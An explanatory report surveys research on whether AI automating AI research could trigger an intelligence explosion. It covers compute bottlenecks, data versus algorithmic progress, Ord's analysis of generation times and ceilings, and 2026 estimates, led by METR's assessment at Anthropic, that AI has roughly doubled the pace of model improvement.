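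Whitfill and Wu were also the first to estimate s for leading AI companies. They collected figures from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and they measured how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee.

The first specification counts all compute equally, regardless of the size of the experiments it is used for. It gives an s of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's leading models. Those models have grown so much that experiments of this size have become more expensive, even though calculations have become cheaper. This specification gives an s of −0.10. In the model, s cannot be negative, but the estimate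 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

An explosion therefore looks possible under one specification and very unlikely under the other, and both have problems. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio were constant, getting its value wrong would matter little. But the second specification calculates the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so the assumption holds that number constant for the whole decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

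The first specification uses better data. If it were correct, though, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely. The result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered s to 0.89, which indicates complements rather than substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu urge caution because the data are unreliable, the sample has only four companies and they can't tell which specification is right. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive. The main unknown is whether researchers need larger experiments as the leading models grow.

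### Where research compute goes

Companies' spending shows that experiments matter a great deal at present. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs that produce released models and the rest to the work leading up to them.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, using documents that the companies published before selling shares. Final runs accounted for about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share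 of the calculations than of the spending.

OpenAI employs some of the best researchers in the field and still spent about nine times as much on this preparatory work as on final runs. It would presumably have spent less if careful thought could easily replace experiments. But good researchers were scarce and expensive at the time, and a company with almost free researchers might plan each experiment far more carefully, so we can't tell from the spending shares how easily thought can replace experiments.

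No leading AI company has had to work with a fixed stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a company's stock of chips stopped growing, its automated researchers would compete with their own experiments for computing power, since both run on chips. Even the recent model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the division of compute between researchers and experiments to future research.

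### More and better experiments on the same chips

Sceptics have often taken a value of s from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson discusses an Epoch post that used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At about that value, unlimited AI labour would make progress only about six times as fast. The economic estimates he had heard of imply maximum speed-ups of 2 to 100 times.

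Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it many thousands of times. Estimates over longer periods are also higher, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise around whichever input has become cheaper. Factories might take decades to do this, but he thinks fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

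He also argues that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms improve the leading models by the same proportion. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly in ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it didn't.

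That is good evidence against the strict version of the objection, in which only the largest experiments count. It is weaker evidence for the claim that compute hardly matters, because companies' total research compute grew enormously over the same decade.

Better researchers could also choose better experiments and stop the failures sooner. Davidson cites a very small survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

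They also describe a less encouraging test by METR. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The budget covered both the agents' running costs and their experiments, so they seem to have stalled because they ran out of good ideas, not computing power.

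Davidson adds that the objection holds only if every route to better AI needs a lot of compute. Researchers might, for instance, improve the software tools around a model without retraining it. He concludes that s probably lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than thirtyfold. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he reached it partly by talking to AI researchers.

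He expects such a bottleneck to have little effect early in an explosion. But the difference is already large in the table after a thousandfold increase in labour, which raises output 32-fold if s is 1 and only tenfold if s is 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software progress alone could multiply effective training compute (compute times algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

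### Whether small runs can stand in for large ones

If a company could predict the result of a full-size training run from a run a thousandth the size, it could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second specification but show that a constant advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep loosening the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

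Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from small training runs before. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data, and they recommended too little data, partly because their experiments were small. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022 with a recipe known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it.

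Gundlach and colleagues examined how much of the field's progress shows up in small training runs. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for about an eightfold gain. Adding published estimates for several others brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

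They then compared the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 350-fold for the training runs of 2023. The Chinchilla correction also mattered more in larger runs. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The exact figures are uncertain because the largest models they trained had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023.

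Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a later change, mixture of experts, in which a model uses only part of its network for each piece of text. They assume it always halves the compute an ordinary transformer needs. If a company trains ever larger models of this kind, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but stays the same compared with an ordinary transformer.

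A company with a fixed stock of chips would lose the gains that come from training larger models. It might also miss discoveries, because an algorithm that helps only in runs ten times larger than its chips allow would look useless in every test it could run. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they outgrow the available training compute, after which even a large improvement in the algorithms has no effect.

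The same authors reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) partly supports this reply. It finds that the largest gains depend on compute, but that researchers could keep making others if the supply of compute suddenly stopped growing. It predicts that automated search will be especially good at finding these other gains.

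A fixed stock of chips can still be large. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a survey of past innovations, distinguishes the total calculations needed to develop an idea from the number of chips needed at one time. Testing a better way to divide work among chips, for example, may take few calculations but require many chips at once. A leading company could continue this kind of research with the chips it already has.

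*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a much stricter rule, in which the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Taken literally, this means the time horizon would stop growing if the stock of chips stayed fixed. But the ratio between the two growth rates comes from OpenAI's past, when compute grew quickly and people did most of the research, so it is a poor guide to what a huge automated staff could do.

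### Better data or better algorithms

Like Ho, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress credited to algorithms came from training data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and he thinks this is almost entirely because its developers used more data and chose data closer to the tasks used to test models. He also points to companies' spending on experts who write questions and worked answers. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes".

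As a test, Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website in 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment used one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. It covered only pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text.

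Better data cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, and better training recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Combining the newest data and recipe cut it only about fifteenfold, so the gains partly overlapped. The models tested were tiny by current standards. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text, but large ones can also learn from poorer text and may do better with more of it. Many recipe improvements mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

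Even so, the result supports Millidge on an important point. It matters for the loop because improving data may take different work from improving algorithms. Most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and researchers can improve a selection only so far. Ho and Whitfill say they might consider an explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to come from data.

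Automated researchers might be good at this work, though. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that many past improvements in data came from trial and error that automated researchers could do, such as training small models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues also mention earlier work suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

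AI systems can also write new training data. Companies already use artificial data widely, and Millidge himself credits it with much of Qwen3's improvement. For reinforcement learning, developers build practice environments, such as a copy of a shopping website where a model learns to complete orders. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could help design these environments, and that the supply of such data may be easier to expand than the supply of good web pages.

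It is less clear how far this can go. The experiment on Patel's site didn't test artificial data, and producing such data also takes chips. Millidge thinks that models still lack the core learning ability an AGI would need, since they require so much specially prepared practice. He expects that covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. Automation could cut the cost, but it wouldn't resolve his point about learning ability.

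### Testing the limits directly

One of the three kinds of experiment that Ho and Whitfill propose would separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, which the study on Patel's site has now done for small models. A second would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have partly answered that question. Most of the individual changes they tested seemed to help about equally at every size they tried, but the largest gain grew with scale.

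The third resembles the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggested, but varies only the researchers' compute budgets. It would give the most direct evidence about s. If teams with little compute found nearly as many improvements as teams with a lot, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress only weakly. If the teams with little compute fell far behind despite having equally good researchers, adding AI researchers would probably not help them much. Nobody has published such a trial for leading AI companies.

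Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the whole dispute. To test whether an improvement works at the largest scale, researchers need enough compute for a leading company's biggest training run, and few organisations have that much.

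## How long each round of improvement takes and where growth stops

Even a company with enough compute for every experiment has to wait while its next model trains. Mathematical models in which growth reaches infinity often leave out this wait or assume it can shrink forever. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 calculation, which Ord retells in simplified form, is an early example. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next, as in Yudkowsky's later example. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four years.

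The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while only people work on it, and that it falls faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. As computing gets cheaper, a steady budget buys more artificial scientists every year. If a year's budget could buy as much capacity, at the starting price, as the whole human computer science community, the model reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so even very large spending cuts only delay the date.

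Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where equations stop being valid, so he didn't take this one literally. He predicted only that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He compared the effect to receiving a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, in one year.

### Growth in rounds

In Solomonoff's equations, every small improvement speeds up the next one immediately. Ord instead treats improvement as happening in rounds, with an AI system getting better only at the end of each round. He calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

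Growth in separate rounds can differ greatly from continuous growth. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a monthly rate equal to its own square. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after one month. If the AI instead adds the square of A once a month, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five months. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount.

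Infinite growth therefore requires shorter and shorter rounds. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain from it, Ord's theorem is:

growth is singular if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

The symbol Σ means the sum over all rounds. For A to grow without limit before some date, the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before then. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, or A would level off. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In the table, A starts at 1 and the first round takes a month.

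| Length of successive rounds, in months | What each round does to A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | adds A² | over 3 million after 5 months, never infinite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | multiplies it by 2^A | a 620-digit number after about 2 months, never infinite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | adds 1 | infinite at month 2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | adds 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, … | never above 2 |

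The same condition applies to Solomonoff's faster computers. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that growth becomes infinite in a finite time if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

A small change in how long each round takes can decide whether A reaches infinity in a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months instead of 1/n, all the rounds together take about 100 months, and A reaches infinity by then even if each round adds only 1/n to it. But half a month before that, A is only a little over 500. The loop in the second row of the table, which never reaches infinity, passes 500 in its second month. Whether a model contains an infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI would improve in the years people care about.

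### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law model that most economists use, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this result depends on the model's formula. If a quantity A grows at a rate of A × log A, for example, its percentage growth rate keeps rising but A never reaches infinity. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the A × log A formula because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

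In continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming singular (reaching infinity in a finite time), but only in a narrow range of cases. If rounds of improvement can't become arbitrarily short, however, singular growth is impossible, so any growth faster than exponential must be of this non-singular kind. Ord considers this kind likelier than singular growth because he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the length of a round arbitrarily close to zero.

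Such growth can still be extremely fast. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in the first year and 80-million-fold in two years.

The Jones model reaches infinity when r is above 1 because it assumes that every gain in efficiency immediately speeds up research. With rounds of fixed length, growth at the same r would be faster than exponential but never infinite.

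### Loops that take seconds and loops that take decades

AI could improve AI in several ways, with very different generation times. The table combines examples from Ord with estimates from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| Loop | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| An AI agent rewrites the software around its model | seconds |
| Developers refine a model they have already trained | as little as a day |
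| Developers train a new leading model | about 3 months |
| Chipmakers produce enough of a new chip to match the existing stock | about a year |
| Builders complete a new chip factory | years |
| Engineers replace the most advanced method of printing chips | decades |

Short improvement loops each cover only a small part of what makes AI better, although they look the most explosive. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its own surrounding software to make some gains and then stop improving, because the model inside hasn't changed. Larger improvements require a new model or new chips, which take longer.

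Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip design, then chip production. They consider the slower loops more likely to keep accelerating once AI runs them. Considering each loop separately and ignoring obstacles such as regulation, they estimate the probability of sustained acceleration at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. For production, they reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that any improvement in the robots adds to this growth. They think AI is now very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, as in the "fast takeoff" Bostrom described in 2014, partly because each new model takes time to train.

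Developers could shorten training time, because a gain in efficiency lets them either train a better model or train an equally good one sooner. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Davidson estimates that if training took no time, efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. With training included, developers need a sixth doubling, which they use to train an equally good model with half the compute. If halving the compute halves the training time, the whole cycle of improvement then runs twice as fast. Software progress therefore still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer.

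The delay is much greater if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson modelled this case in a spreadsheet, starting from software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity. The starting speed also varies somewhat between rows.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
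|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or developers find large improvements that don't require retraining. In the model, growth becomes infinite only because training keeps getting faster without limit. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end this growth early.

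### Ceilings

Growth could also end because AI can't get any better. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems. Ord thinks an explosion might stop well below that level. Silicon chips may be far worse than the best possible hardware, and neural networks far worse than the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack skills that people find hard to put into words. The systems may also become too large and complicated to improve. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence.

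Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much room is left, measured in effective compute:

- Better software could add about a trillionfold. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations, and the note assumes that the first AI to match top experts will need 10²⁹. Training could therefore become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Davidson and Houlden add another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to work within biological constraints.
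- Better chips could add a few millionfold. Today's chips do about 10¹³ calculations per joule of energy. Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, permits roughly 3 × 10¹⁹. The current kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold.
- More chips could add about 300,000-fold. AI could use a hundred times its current share of the world's electricity, and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply 3,000-fold.

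The software estimate is the least reliable. It assumes that a calculation in an AI system is about equivalent to one in a brain. It also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before any learning began, so human learning may be harder to match than estimated.

A shortage of training data could stop growth much sooner, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would only slow an explosion down. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. If AI researchers invent a replacement, the next models will understand it less well until AI systems have written comparable material. Paying experts to demonstrate difficult work will also stop helping once AI is better than they are.

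According to the note, these handicaps should make every step harder by about the same amount. If every round takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each round is still shorter than the last, and in Ord's theorem a finite total time stays finite. But if the handicap grew from one round to the next, it could stop the acceleration, and nobody has measured whether it would stay constant. Forethought also concedes that a fixed amount of compute for training might halve r, which could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

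### From human speed to machine speed

A minimum generation time would limit the growth rate but wouldn't stop growth. Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely and describes the phases that might follow. While people do the research, A grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The machine-speed phase is exponential only if every round raises A by the same percentage; if every round added the same amount, growth would be linear.

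Suppose each round raises efficiency by 50%. The first round takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one month. Efficiency initially grows a little more than twofold a year. After 50 months, it has risen about a thousandfold and rounds have reached their minimum length, after which it grows about 130-fold a year. If the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, efficiency reaches it in a little over four more years. With no minimum round length and no ceiling, efficiency would become infinite at month 60.

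Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Developers could already try out some improvements to a trained model in a day, and fruit flies, which carry small biological computers, can double their numbers in about a day. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a chip factory may never reproduce as quickly as a fly.

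Growth could also level off more than once. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, a software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, and AI that designs and builds chips later sets off another explosion. In another, progress accelerates only when chip factories are automated as well as software research and chip design, and the explosion starts at about the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024.

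### How much progress in one year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimated probabilities for the speed and size of a software explosion. They ran simulations using ranges of values for how much research speeds up when AI first takes over all of it, for r, and for how far software is from its ceiling. The range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same time.

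A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, which includes the growth in chips. At that pace effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. Software alone has recently improved about threefold a year, and at that rate would take more than six years to match this gain. Ten years of progress is a ten-billionfold gain, which would be most of the improvement that Forethought estimates is possible in software.

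The most speculative assumption is how far efficiency can improve before it hits a ceiling. To estimate this, the authors asked various people how far it could improve beyond the level of the brain, and had others review the results. Replying to a reader, Davidson agreed that the range should probably be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would also make an early plateau more likely. The 20% estimate for a ten-year leap is therefore much less certain than it looks.

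### Recognising an explosion

Ord warns that data from a limited period can neither prove nor rule out an explosion, and this applies to rounds too. In the example with 50% gains, efficiency follows the same path for the first 50 months whether or not rounds have a minimum length. A measured r above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, but Ord would also look at whether r is changing and how much shorter rounds could become. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

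Ord also cautions that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion in the mathematical sense, even if it ran at a steady ten times its old pace. He expects AI capabilities to speed up more than safety research or the ability of companies and governments to respond. Each new model could be a much bigger advance on the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

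## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The best-documented estimate, which METR published in November 2026, is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. No AI company has reported a tenfold speedup in research. But AI writes over 80% of the code Anthropic approves, Anthropic's engineers each produce eight times as much code as they used to, and one measure of OpenAI's models has improved seven times as fast since February. These figures measure different things, so they could all be right.

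AI can take over much of researchers' work without making them much more productive, and progress can speed up by less than their productivity rises. If coding takes 30% of a research team's time and AI takes over all of it, the team still has the other 70% of its work to do, so it finishes at most about 1.4 times as many projects. Progress speeds up by less than that if the projects also have to wait for experiments on a fixed number of chips.

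### The share of the work

The coding figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. By then, engineers mostly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing the code themselves.

The share of over 80%, which Nolan (2026) also reported in Fortune, measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how much human time it took. If an engineer rejects two versions and spends an afternoon getting Claude to fix the third, all of that code may still count as Claude's. Reviewing can be a large part of the job. According to one of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed automatic tests on real software problems.

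Anthropic's more informative figure is the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that quarter of the work took people no time at all, the same staff could get through about 1.35 times as much as they could alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd adds that other methods give similar dates. But AI probably took over the easiest tasks first, so the rest may go more slowly.

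The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI for its own coding rose a hundredfold. This is the most dramatic figure and the hardest to interpret. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and the rise doesn't measure how much the company's research improved.

Two measures of automation can differ widely within one company. At Google DeepMind in October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

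### How much more researchers get done

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad the total.

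Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the figure still implies a large productivity gain. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and finds that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he considered. For example, if every research result needs a fixed amount of code, eight times the code means eight times the results. If researchers can partly substitute code for other work, and code has a weight of one third in their output, eight times the code still doubles what they produce, because 2 is the cube root of 8.

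Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption about the value of a line of code is the obvious one to question. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write, such as one that draws a chart they look at once. Eight times as much code of that kind might add very little research.

Controlled trials avoid this problem by timing the work. METR (2025) ran one with software developers working on real tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is almost no guide to what agents can do now. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

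The most quoted productivity figure, a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic used in February 2026 to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence, and criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully.

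Ryan Greenblatt doubts the fourfold gain too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he writes that he would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were right, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the figure proved far too high. This disagreement is easier to investigate than most about an intelligence explosion. He would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the question than from a representative sample, and he would adjust for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy.

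### What METR found at Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's staff studied that question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, interviews with about fifteen employees, and records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

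Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited the researchers while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

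METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

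The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make some of the acceleration an illusion, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that most of them have clear answers, so the pace may not have doubled for messier work.

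The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. An earlier estimate from Anthropic's data was about 1.7, and including the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Few people expected this much. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

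METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help its competitors move faster. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The published 1.9 is only part of METR's case, and readers have to take the rest, including the analysis of bottlenecks, on trust.

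The company's own wording calls for some caution. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, which most people would round to 2.

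The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI's share of the research work a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it already has. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

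Cotra's claim depends mostly on whether its "if" condition holds. METR compared two average paces, and a single doubling could be the start of self-sustaining acceleration or a one-time increase.

### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

One such increase had already happened at about the end of 2024, when AI companies began to release reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about that time on three of its four measures. It found no speedup on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for such conditions.

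The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that began in 2024, argues that Anthropic may have gone through the same change as OpenAI, a year later. The best score on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, mostly because of OpenAI, which overtook everyone else. Anthropic's scores kept their earlier pace in 2024 and began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. If coding agents had added a second speed-up to the first, progress at the frontier should now be about four times as fast as it was before 2024, and it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

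This is a serious rival explanation, and METR partly concedes it, saying that other factors mattered more in late 2025. The timing also supports it, because a model that appeared in October 2025 came out of research from the months before, when Anthropic's staff were working with weaker agents than the ones they praised in 2026. The argument doesn't explain as easily why the fast pace has lasted through the newest internal models.

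In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and suggests that Anthropic's progress may have jumped once when it trained Mythos, a larger model than its predecessors, and may have risen moderately faster since then because staff use Mythos in their research. METR argues against a jump alone. dprkay says that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points well. AI labour would then account for a smaller speedup than if the slope had nearly doubled.

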